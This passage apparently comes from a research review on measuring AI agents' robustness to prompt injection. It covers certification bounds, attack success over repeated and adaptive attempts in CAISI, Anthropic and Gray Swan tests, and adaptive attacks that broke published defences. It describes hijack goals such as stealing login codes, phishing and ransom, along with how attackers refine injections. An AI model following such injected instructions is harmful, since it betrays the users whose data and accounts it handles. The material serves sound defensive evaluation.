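Agents also choose among tools that strangers have published, so the tool descriptions are untrusted input. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, estimate how often an agent still picks a suitable tool when someone adds misleading ones. They first called their method ToolCert and later renamed it LLMCert-T. *CAGE* (2026), a paper on authorising agents' tool calls, describes the original version as giving lower bounds on accuracy. The current version gives upper bounds on accuracy, so it can show that an agent is weak but not that it is robust.

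In the main test, the agent's search component picks ten tools from a pool of 300, and its language model chooses one. In each round, another language model takes the agent's last choice into account and adds five tools to the pool, replacing the five from the round before. A trial succeeds only if the agent chooses well in every round. After 1,000 trials, a standard statistical formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the success probability.

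For tools that only appear suitable, this bound was 0.81 with no added tools, 0.50 after one round, 0.30 after five and 0.20 after ten. Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because more rounds give the agent more chances to fail. But adaptation also matters, since the bound after ten rounds was 0.37, rather than 0.20, when the tools were revised just as many times without regard to the agent's choices. Always including a suitable tool among the ten raised the bound from 0.20 to only 0.43, so the agent often chose badly even when a good option was available. The models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

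The bound of 0.20 applies to one program for generating tools, and Yeon and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger generator could lower it further. It is therefore a careful measurement of one kind of attacker rather than a certificate in the usual sense. However, it does cover several rounds and an attacker who responds to the agent, which RobustRAG's certificate does not.

### When the next read depends on the last

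RobustRAG's proof assumes a fixed list of passages, most of them not poisoned, but an agent builds its list as it goes. In the trip-planning example, the agent might read ten pages about a city, decide on a district and then search for hotels there. If one poisoned page changes the choice of district, all ten results of the next search may be different, and the attacker may have written most of them.

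The count stays valid only if the vote also protects each decision about what to read next. Under CROP's argument for individual moves, the agent reads the same honest pages as it would have without the attack if no decision changes at any step. This requires a certificate for every step and an environment that responds the same way each time. But search results and hotel prices change from hour to hour, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Xiang and colleagues switched this randomness off to make their analysis possible.

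Text that stays in the agent's context is less of a problem for the theory. The game-playing programs also base their decisions on several past frames, and in Kumar, Levine and Feizi's tests a distorted frame stays distorted for as long as the program uses it but counts against the budget only once. However, their attacker cannot change a frame that the program has already seen, whereas someone who can edit an agent's saved notes can change text that the agent has already read.

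The need to combine sources is a more serious obstacle. Voting works when each passage could answer the question alone. To book a trip, the agent needs the dates from an email, the free days from the calendar and the price from a hotel's page. A model that sees only one of these can't propose the right booking, so the right booking can't win the vote. Xiang and colleagues limit their work to questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into simple ones. Splitting helps with public facts, which many pages repeat, but not with the dates of the user's meeting if they appear in only one email.

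Tan and colleagues' comparison offers some evidence on how reading passages in isolation affects accuracy. It includes HotpotQA, a set of questions designed to require more than one passage. Without an attack, RobustRAG, which reads each passage separately, answered 57% of them correctly with Mistral-7B, against 55% for a system that read all the passages together. With Vicuna-7B, it answered 44% correctly, again against 55%. So separate reading does not always fail on such questions, perhaps because a single passage sometimes gives enough of a hint. Under attack, though, RobustRAG with Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer on 24% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 9% on Natural Questions.

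An agent must also act, and actions are harder to compare than answers. Separate models might propose the same hotel with different dates, room types or payment methods, so no complete booking would win a vote. RobustRAG's certified accuracy is already much lower for open-ended answers than for multiple choice, and a booking has many more details than a short answer. An uncertified action also does more harm than an uncertified answer, which the user can check before relying on it.

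The formula for whole episodes could in principle cover harmful actions, because it applies to any outcome that either happens or doesn't. Suppose a program makes an unwanted payment in 0.1% of its noisy runs. An attacker with B equal to σ could raise that rate to at most 1.8%. But this proof, like Cohen's, needs numerical observations and a limit on the size of the change, so it does not apply to a web page that a stranger wrote.

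If an agent uses voting and an action needs more than k′ votes, an attacker with k′ passages cannot bring it about without support from an honest source. But the same rule blocks any legitimate action that too few sources support. For example, an instruction to pay an invoice usually arrives in a single email, so a rule that stops the agent from paying a forged invoice would also stop it from paying a genuine one.

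## Experiments that vary the number of attempts

A measured success rate applies only to the number of tries the testers made, whereas a certificate holds for any number of tries, as long as each stays within the stated limits. AgentDojo and many similar tests used one try per scenario. Since 2025, several groups have published results for 10 to 200 tries. Success rose with the number of tries in nearly all of them, but how much it rose depends on what changes between tries. An attacker may repeat the same text, take another from a list, or write a new one after seeing how the agent responded.

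### Repeating the same attack

An early measurement, from January 2025, appears in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a US government body that tests AI models. Its staff used AgentDojo to attack an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the time one of the most resistant models on that test. They gave the attacker five goals:

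- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a stranger the user's two-factor login code
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

The average success rate rose from 57% with one try at each attack to 80% with 25 tries. The attacks did not improve between tries, but a model's responses vary randomly, so an agent that ignores an injection once may follow it the next time.

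If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try, all 25 tries would fail less than once in a billion cases. The 20% of attacks that failed every time must therefore have had a much lower chance than the average. Even an attack with a 10% chance per try would fail 25 times in a row only 7% of the time.

CAISI also found that success rates differed widely between the five goals. Stealing the files rarely worked, but it does far more damage than sending a harmless email, and an average success rate gives both the same weight. Running the malicious program was dangerous and likely to succeed.

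Improving the attack raised the success rate more than repeating it did. In AgentDojo's office suite, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks that they had not used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated workplaces. A curve of success over repeated tries therefore applies only to the set of attacks tested, and a better attack may succeed more often on its first try than those attacks do after many.

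### From one attempt to 200

In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, reading the screen and clicking. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, and it had up to 200 tries at each scenario. Anthropic's safeguards were classifiers that look for injections and alert the model. These are the results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

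| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Success rate for one attempt | Scenarios with a success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| With safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

The two columns have different denominators. The second is a rate per scenario, and its percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios Anthropic gives for this test in later cards. The first seems to be an average over all 200 tries at each scenario. Anthropic gives a one-attempt rate of 0.29% for an older, weaker version of the attacker. That rate matches 8 successes in 2,800 tries (200 at each of 14 scenarios), but it could not come from one try per scenario, where a single success would be 7%. If the attacker improved as it went along, its first try may have succeeded less than 17.8% of the time.

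The safeguards cut the attack success rate per attempt by almost half, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 11 to 8, so they protect less against a persistent attacker than against one who tries once. Similarly, without safeguards, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a rate per attempt of 28.0%, well above the newer model's 17.8%, yet the attacker broke 78.6% of the scenarios for both models. The rates per scenario are rough, since each of the 14 scenarios accounts for seven percentage points, and 11 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 52% to 92% on similar tasks.

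In coding tasks, the same card reports no successful attacks on Opus 4.6, even with 200 tries per scenario and no safeguards. This is strong evidence about this attacker at 200 tries. But 200 failures in one scenario are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5% per try, and at 1.5% an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 tries.

### Why the results fall below the formula

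For Opus 4.6 without safeguards, the chance p that a single try succeeds is 0.178. If tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 79% for eight tries and almost exactly 100% for 200. The real attacker needed up to 200 tries to reach about 79%. With safeguards, the formula reaches 57% after eight or nine tries.

The formula overshoots because 0.178 is an average over scenarios with different probabilities of success. If scenario i has probability pᵢ, the expected share of broken scenarios is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all scenarios. With 200 tries, raising a scenario's probability from 0 to 2% makes it almost certain to break, but raising it from 20% to 40% makes no detectable difference because the scenario would almost certainly have broken anyway. The second increase raises the average without adding to the number of broken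 scenarios. For a given average, any variation between scenarios therefore lowers the expected share that break.

One pattern that reproduces the Opus 4.6 figures is that three of the 14 scenarios never fail and the other 11 fail in 22.7% of attempts. The average failure rate is then 17.8%, and the attacker breaks 11 scenarios, or 78.6%. Other patterns also fit, but all of them require a few scenarios to be far more resistant than the rest.

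The formula is therefore an upper limit for an attacker whose attempts are independent and equally good. Only an attacker whose later attempts are better than the earlier ones should exceed it.

### Drawing attacks from a fixed list

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with several partners, including CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from entries to its public competitions because they worked against several models. The scores give the probability that an attacker finds a working attack within k tries. The last column applies the independence formula to the rounded one-attempt rates:

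| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Formula for 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

For Opus 5, the formula gives 3.9% after ten attempts and 5.8% after 15. Rounding explains some of the difference from the reported figures. If the one-attempt rate was really 0.35%, the formula would give 3.4% and 5.1%. In that case, the reported figure for ten attempts is consistent with independence, and the one for 15 is slightly below what the formula gives.

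For Fable 5.1, rounding explains all of the discrepancy. Anthropic also reports five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and from that figure the formula gives the reported 0.7% and 1.0%. This agreement does not show that the weaknesses are evenly spread, because clustering hardly affects the curve with so few successes and so few tries. If each scenario had the same number of runs, five successes in five different scenarios would predict 1.0% after 15 tries, and five in a single scenario would predict 0.9%. Most successes in fact occurred in tasks with a graphical interface, where the rate after 15 tries was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use.

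The gap is clearer for a weaker model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published the model's scores on an earlier edition of the benchmark in its July 2026 card for Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, and from that rate the formula predicts 38% after 15 attempts. The reported figure was 20.0%, which the formula predicts after about seven attempts.

Scores from different editions are not comparable. The July edition had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 tries, compared with 4.8% in the later edition. If its score on the first 28 scenarios had stayed the same, the nine new ones would have to average about 14% to explain the increase. By September, the set-up had also changed so that classifiers that look for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests could pass a request to an older model to answer.

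This fallback happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. Anthropic found no sign that it distorted the result, with one success in 1,653 runs where the older model answered and four in 5,471 where Fable 5.1 did. Fable 5's success rates were 1.13% with the fallback and 1.43% without. Both are higher than the 0.6% reported for one attempt, so that figure can't be an average of them. The two calculations may weight scenarios differently.

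A fixed list also limits what extra tries can achieve. The fifteenth attack was written without knowledge of how the first 14 failed, and often for a different model. Anthropic notes that models usually do worse on the benchmark if competition participants had attacked them directly, and it leaves such models out of the September comparison.

### Two successes in 2,800 attempts

Anthropic repeated the graphical-interface test with Fable 5.1, again making 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%). They were in different scenarios, so at least one attempt succeeded in 14% of scenarios. The table compares this with other results without safeguards and with thinking turned on. The numbers of successes for Fable 5 and for Opus 5 in July were calculated from the published percentages.

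| Model and card | Successful attempts | Broken scenarios | Formula for 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, September | 2 (0.07%) | 2 of 14 (14%) | 13% |
| Opus 5, September | 5 (0.18%) | 1 of 14 (7%) | 30% |
| Opus 5, July | 15 (0.54%) | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Fable 5, September | 70 (2.50%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 99% |

An attacker's success rate can vary widely between tasks. In the July test, the attacker succeeded in 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 overall, but all 15 successes came from one scenario, where the rate was 7.5%. This attacker never succeeded on the other 13 tasks. A company whose agents do tasks like the one in the vulnerable scenario should plan for the higher rate.

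The rate per scenario doesn't show how often the attacker succeeds, because a scenario counts as broken whether 1 or 150 of 200 tries succeed. In September, attackers broke two scenarios with Fable 5.1 and one with Opus 5, although only two attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. Anthropic reasonably regards the difference between two and five successes as noise, and the difference between one and two broken scenarios is no firmer a basis for ranking the models.

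The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic turned on its injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, the rate per attempt against Opus 5 without thinking fell from 3.57% to 3.29%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from four to five. The probes are unlikely to have weakened any scenario. With so few scenarios, a single lucky attempt can raise the count by one.

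Neither rate shows when the successes occurred. A limit of ten tries per sender would stop an attacker who first breaks a scenario on try 190, but not one who breaks it on the third try.

### Attackers who learn between tries

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) followed attackers round by round in *Adaptive Adversaries*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender. The attacking model writes a text, sees the defender's answer and its score, and writes another, for up to 15 rounds. The defender remembers nothing from earlier rounds. It writes out its decision without running any tools, so the benchmark tests the model's judgement rather than a whole agent.

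Each defender faced 315 series of up to 15 rounds. The table gives the share of series with at least one success by the end of each round:

| Round | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The ICML abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. In both versions, a test that stopped after the first round would have found almost nothing. They stopped at round 15 to save computation, when the curve was still rising.

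Here the result is higher than the 4.7% that the formula predicts after 15 rounds, based on the overall first-round rate. This alone does not prove that the attackers learned, because the first-round rate is based on three successes in 945 series. The true rate could be as high as 0.9%, in which case the formula would predict 13%.

A separate experiment provides better evidence about the effect of feedback. On three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's answers succeeded in 13 of 36 series. Attackers without that access succeeded in none of 36, with the same limit of 15 tries. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but excluding them still leaves a large difference. Opus 4.6 was the attacker in 11 of the 13 successes, so the value of feedback seems to depend heavily on the attacking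 model.

The experiment does not show which part of the history helped, the attacker's own earlier texts or the defender's answers. An attacker that can't see its earlier texts may write nearly the same one 15 times, and seeing them could be enough to avoid this, even without the defender's answers. The distinction matters because an attacker who sends emails may never see the agent's response.

Successes also clustered in this benchmark. Six of the 21 scenarios had none, while one in which the model drafts replies to support tickets produced 30 of the 108. That scenario's scoring is lenient, because a forbidden referral code counts as a success even if it appears only in the reply to the attacker's own ticket.

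The models differed in which scenarios they failed most often. When the defender was a coding assistant with another user's password in its context, Opus 4.6 failed in 9 of 15 series and the other two models failed in one series each. When the attacker forged new review scores for a conference paper, Gemini failed in 8 of 15 series and the others in none. Jain and colleagues repeated both scenarios with 60 series per model and found the same pattern. Opus 4.6 failed in 30 of the password series, and Gemini failed in 26 of the forged-score series. Two models with similar averages can therefore be suited to quite different tasks.

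Extra attempts helped the attacker less when the defender remembered the earlier ones. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 as the attacker succeeded in 31 of 54 series against defenders that started afresh each time, and in 17 of 54 against defenders that kept the conversation. When the attacker's instructions took the defender's memory into account, it succeeded in only 8 of 54. A defender that sees ten suspicious requests in a row has more evidence than one that sees only the tenth, so an agent that opens a new session for every email loses this advantage.

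A series of texts that breaks a scenario once may fail when sent again. Jain and colleagues sent 62 successful series to the same model three more times each, and about two-thirds of these repeats succeeded.

The combined results of the three attacking models include 25, 30 and 53 different successful texts against the three defenders, compared with 15, 16 and 24 for the best single attacker. But the three attackers together had three times as many series as one attacker. No single attacker was given that many, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of using different models from the benefit of more tries.

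### Whether many attempts are a fair assumption

Anthropic calls the Shade tests "a deliberately permissive threat model", in which the attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets many tries at each. Anthropic believes real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they do not know how the target is set up and repeated attempts make detection more likely. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic adds that the scenarios are simplified and that the agent can always find the injection, and concludes that success rates would probably be lower in practice.

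The argument about detection is convincing when the attacker targets one person. Someone who receives 200 strange emails from the same source will probably notice, and a mail provider may block the sender much earlier. The argument is weaker when the attacker does not care who the victim is, because the attacker can send one email to each of a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic points out in the Fable 5.1 card.

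The benchmark scores can't predict how many of those thousand attempts would succeed. At Fable 5.1's average of 0.07%, the expected number is 0.7, but that average covers many attacks and tasks. The thousand agents would all read the same text, and many might be doing the same task, such as summarising an inbox. This is closer to CAISI's experiment, in which testers repeated one attack, than to 1,000 draws from a list of attacks and tasks. The attacker may get nothing if the text doesn't work on this task, but about 75 users would be affected if it works as often as Shade's attacks did in Opus 5's one weak scenario.

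Clustering therefore helps a defender only while the attacker does not know where the weak spots are. An attacker who finds one can aim every later attempt at it. They may be able to find it without alerting any victim by testing attacks on their own account with the same product. CAISI suggests measuring repeated attempts wherever they are possible, reasoning that an attacker who can easily try again is more likely to succeed eventually.

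An ordinary spam campaign sends far more than 200 emails, so a limit of 200 tries is in some ways restrictive. How much these tests favor the attacker depends mostly on what the attacker learns from each try. A real attacker may have many more tries than Shade but learn much less from each.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 give success rates for several numbers of attempts, by type of task, and with and without safeguards. For the Shade tests, they include both the rate per attempt and the rate per scenario, which makes the comparisons above possible. They do not list the number of successes in each scenario or the attempt on which each success occurred, so readers can infer that weaknesses are concentrated in some scenarios but often can't tell which ones.

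Anthropic's published results on outside benchmarks now cover fewer attempts. For Opus 4.6, it reported up to 100 attempts on an older Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios. The attack success rate after 100 attempts was 21.7% with extended thinking and 14.8% without. Anthropic later retired that benchmark because its models were close to the best possible score, and the replacement stops at 15 attempts. For Opus 5, the rate after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 4.8%, the last reported value, to about 33%, the formula's upper limit.

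The September card also corrects an error that shows how much a test's settings matter. Gray Swan had labelled some runs "without thinking" although the models were thinking. For Opus 5 without thinking, the correction raised the published rate in the graphical-interface test from 0.39% to 3.57% of attempts, and the number of broken scenarios from one to four.

Newer system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI also cover prompt injection. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the prompt injection section of its system card in the commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection in its robustness chapter, alongside jailbreak tests.

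Comparisons between companies mostly rely on Gray Swan's scores. In the September edition, the most robust model not made by Anthropic was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published these figures about its competitors, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and the conditions did not obviously favour Claude. The Claude models ran without their protections against injection, while the others ran in their public versions, possibly with extra safeguards.

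Some results are published as a single percentage, which doesn't show how robustness changes with more attempts. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust against indirect injection and 99.99% robust against direct injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the remaining 2.87% is the failure rate for single attempts, 15 independent attempts could break between 2.87% and 35% of the test cases, depending on how evenly the failures are spread. On Gray Swan's benchmark, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol was 96.9% robust against one attempt and 80% robust against 15.

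## Experiments that vary the attacker's effort, skill and access

A limit on the number of attempts does not limit how good each attempt is. Two attackers may each send 200 injections, but one may have practised on similar tasks, know how the defence works, or see a score after every failure. In several experiments, changing the attacker without changing the number of attempts made more difference than many extra attempts would have.

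### Two attackers with 200 attempts each

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 contains a natural comparison. Gray Swan built two versions of Shade, its automated attacker, and both made 200 attempts at each of the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the results with thinking turned on and without Anthropic's injection probes:

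| Model | Earlier attacker, successful attempts | Earlier attacker, broken scenarios | Stronger attacker, successful attempts | Stronger attacker, broken scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

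With 200 attempts, the earlier attacker broke 68% of the scenarios against Opus 5. A single attempt by the stronger attacker was, on average, more likely to succeed than those 200 attempts combined. Opus 5 resisted the earlier attacker much better than Fable 5 did, but it resisted the stronger attacker slightly worse than Fable 5 did.

The probes kept most of their effect on Opus 5. They cut the attacker's successes to about a seventh in the first test and a fifth in the second. But 18.21% of the stronger attacker's attempts still succeeded, including at least one in each of the 40 scenarios.

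These figures are harder to interpret because Gray Swan trained both attackers on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, with earlier Claude models as targets. Both attackers had this advantage, so it can't explain the difference between them on its own. However, longer training gives an attacker more opportunity to fit those scenarios, so the difference might be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

The fallback also complicates the results, because it passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5. In the second, it answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The 56.87% in the table is therefore an average of zero for Fable 5.1 and nearly 90% for Opus 4.8.

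Opus 4.8 itself became much easier to attack, so the fallback does not explain the rise. When Opus 4.8 answered for Fable 5.1, the earlier attacker succeeded 9.77% of the time. Some of the stronger attacker's successes were against Opus 5, though Anthropic does not say how many. If Opus 4.8 again answered 57% of the requests and failed on all of them, Opus 5 must still have failed on about 79% of the rest.

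Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test rather than a picture of real threats, and plans to make it the main coding benchmark. Gray Swan changed both the length and the variety of the attacker's training, but the card doesn't report how much work either change took. Readers therefore can't tell how much effort an attacker would need to get from 2.68% to 90.93%.

### Twelve published defences

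Nasr and colleagues kept the defences fixed and replaced the attackers that the defences' developers had used. They drew on four kinds of attack. One uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to the text would help. Another trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successes, and a third has a language model rewrite the most promising attacks over many generations. The fourth is people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest. For each defence, they chose the kind they thought most likely to work. The table gives the results of the automated attacks:

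| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds markers or instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for each |
| | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 96–98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for each |
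| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a secret the attacker lacks | MELON | 76–95% |
| | Data Sentinel | every case tested |

These are best read as rates per scenario, because the attacker could revise an attack many times before it counted as a success or a failure. For several defences, success rates were much lower against a fixed list of attacks. On AgentDojo's standard attacks, they were as low as 1% for the two prompt-based defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, similarly found that adaptive attacks bypassed all eight of the agent defences it tested, with success rates above 50%.

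Nasr and colleagues used different test sets for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best of the twelve. The results also don't show how much effort any of the attacks requires, since the attackers had no limit on effort. An attack can require many queries even when the victim sees only one message. Nasr and colleagues note that a standard attack that uses the model's weights takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a 20-token string.

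### Weights, knowledge and feedback

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. An attacker may have the weights, may see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, or may see only the final text. Each level includes everything the next one offers, so in principle an attacker with the weights is at least as strong as one with less access.

In practice, attacks that use the weights often do worse than attacks that only send queries and read the responses. Hofer and colleagues compared an automated attack of each kind on 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal in AgentDojo. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the attack that used the weights succeeded in 24.1% of runs, while the query-only attack succeeded in 45.2%. They attribute this to the weight-based search being unstable at a feasible amount of computation. Published weights may therefore become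 more useful to attackers as search methods improve.

The query-based attack also worked better when a more capable model wrote the injections, although models with strong safety training sometimes refused to write any. With GPT-5 as both attacker and target, about 5% of runs succeeded, and at least one of four attempts worked on 30% of the pairs.

Hofer and colleagues also tested whether injections work less well when the attacker does not know the user's exact request. They optimised each injection over a set of typical tasks, then used it on tasks outside that set. These general injections did as well as those written for one known task, or better. A likely reason is that the agent's context already contains the tool descriptions and file names the attack needs. Keeping the user's request private therefore offers little protection if the attacker can guess what kind of work the agent does.

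Both groups follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its design. The MELON defense runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and if both runs make the same tool call, it treats the call as the result of an injection. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know MELON was there, and 95% of the time when the attacker had its full design.

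Feedback helps attackers see which failed attempts came close. When Nasr and colleagues tested detectors, they gave the attacker the detector's confidence score after every attempt. If the score falls from 0.99 to 0.70, the attacker can tell that a change helped even though the detector still blocked the attack, whereas a plain refusal would look the same both times. Someone who emails a stranger's agent sees no such score, but could get one from any detector they can download and run themselves. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded only if they could see their earlier attempts and the answers. That feedback was text, and the attackers had no access to the model's internals.

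Human attackers do not need scores to succeed. On a subset of the scenarios, the contestants together broke all of them with limited feedback, while the automated search broke 69%. The difference partly reflects the number of contestants, so it does not show that one person is better than one search program.

An attacker without access to the target can practise on another model, with success that depends on how similar the two models are. Injections that Hofer and colleagues optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Attacks seem to transfer better within one developer's model family. In a browser test, Anthropic tried attacks that testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7 on newer models, with ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 2.09% of attempts against Opus 5 and 2.64% against Fable 5.1. The second figure is too high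 as a measure of transfer to Fable 5.1, because an older model had answered in 21 of the 29 successful attempts.

### Counting computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attacker's effort in arithmetic operations. Running a language model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and calculating how each part of the text affects the result takes about another 4NL. The total includes the operations used by the target model, any model that writes the attacks, and the judge that checks the answers.

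The number of attempts is a poor measure of how much computation an attacker uses. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 3.5 trillion operations to write an answer of 250 tokens. One step of the weight-based attack takes about 183 trillion operations, because it runs that model over about 100 tokens for each of 128 candidate changes and also calculates a gradient. Two budgets of ten steps can therefore differ about fiftyfold in computation.

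The study covers jailbreaks, with up to ten steps per request. The table gives the average number of operations, in trillions, at which an attack had worked on half of the requests:

| Target model | Attack using the weights | Rewriting by another model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

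The weight-based attack needed twenty times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, while the templates needed less than three times as much. A defender who tested only the weight-based attack would greatly overestimate how much protection the larger model offers. Safety training also affected the two attacks differently. Templates needed slightly more compute to break a safety-trained version of another model, Qwen3-4B, than to break the original (24.5 trillion operations instead of 21.2 trillion). But the weight-based attack, which never succeeded on half of the requests with the original model, did so with the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations.

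The absolute figures are doubtful. By the formula above, a judge with 8 billion parameters that reads 1,800 tokens performs about 29 trillion operations, more than several of the table's totals. Either the totals leave out part of the judge's work or the stated text lengths are wrong. The comparison between small and large targets is probably more reliable, because the judge is the same in every row.

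The operation count also excludes human labour, so the templates appear to take little effort even though people had to invent them first. The other attacks did not need much computation either. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the weight-based attack on 200 requests in three to ten hours on one graphics card, or about one to three minutes per request.

### Giving every attacker the same budget

Some attackers do most of their work in training, before the first attempt, so a fair comparison has to include it. For prompt injection attacks, Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, count the tokens that an attack's models generate per attempt, convert them into seconds of graphics-card time, and add a share of any earlier training time. They give each attacker the same total and calculate how many attempts it allows.

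On AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target, the results at roughly equal cost were as follows:

| Attacker | Trained beforehand | Attempts per scenario | Broken scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIMiner | yes | 32 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | yes | 41 | 84.1% |
| AutoPI, trying many techniques | no | up to 529 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, refining one starting attack | no | up to 601 | 68.2% |

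How an attacker uses its attempts can matter as much as how many it makes. Climbing the Hill broke almost twice as many scenarios with 41 attempts as the broad version of AutoPI did with 529. Its first attempt alone worked in 42.6% of scenarios, compared with 10.4% for AgentDojo's standard attack. Results also differed considerably between the two versions of AutoPI, although the second used only three-quarters of the budget.

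The attacker trains only once, so the training time per attempt falls as the number of attempts grows. An attempt by Climbing the Hill took about 1.8 seconds of graphics-card time, or 4.7 seconds when an estimated 78 hours of training were spread over the attempts in the study. With ten times as many attempts, the total would be about 2.1 seconds each. An attacker who plans to target millions of inboxes can therefore do much more preparation than these tests allowed for without adding much time to each attempt. The 78 hours are also a low estimate, because Climbing the Hill trained its released version against paid commercial models and did not report what that cost.

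The differences almost disappeared against a more robust target, Claude Haiku 5.5, which Damianakis and Psounis tested in 97 scenarios. The broad version of AutoPI broke six, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke five each, and a single try with AgentDojo's standard attack broke four. Hundreds of attempts and hours of training therefore broke one or two more scenarios than the single try, too small a difference to rank the attacks. The attacks were not compared at equal cost, because the comparison left out the fees for using Haiku.

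Two attacks that use the same GPU time can carry different risks for the attacker, because someone who sends 529 emails is easier to notice than someone who sends 41. GPU time also leaves out the work of the people who built PIMiner's tools or compiled the list of techniques that AutoPI works through.

### The price of a reusable attack

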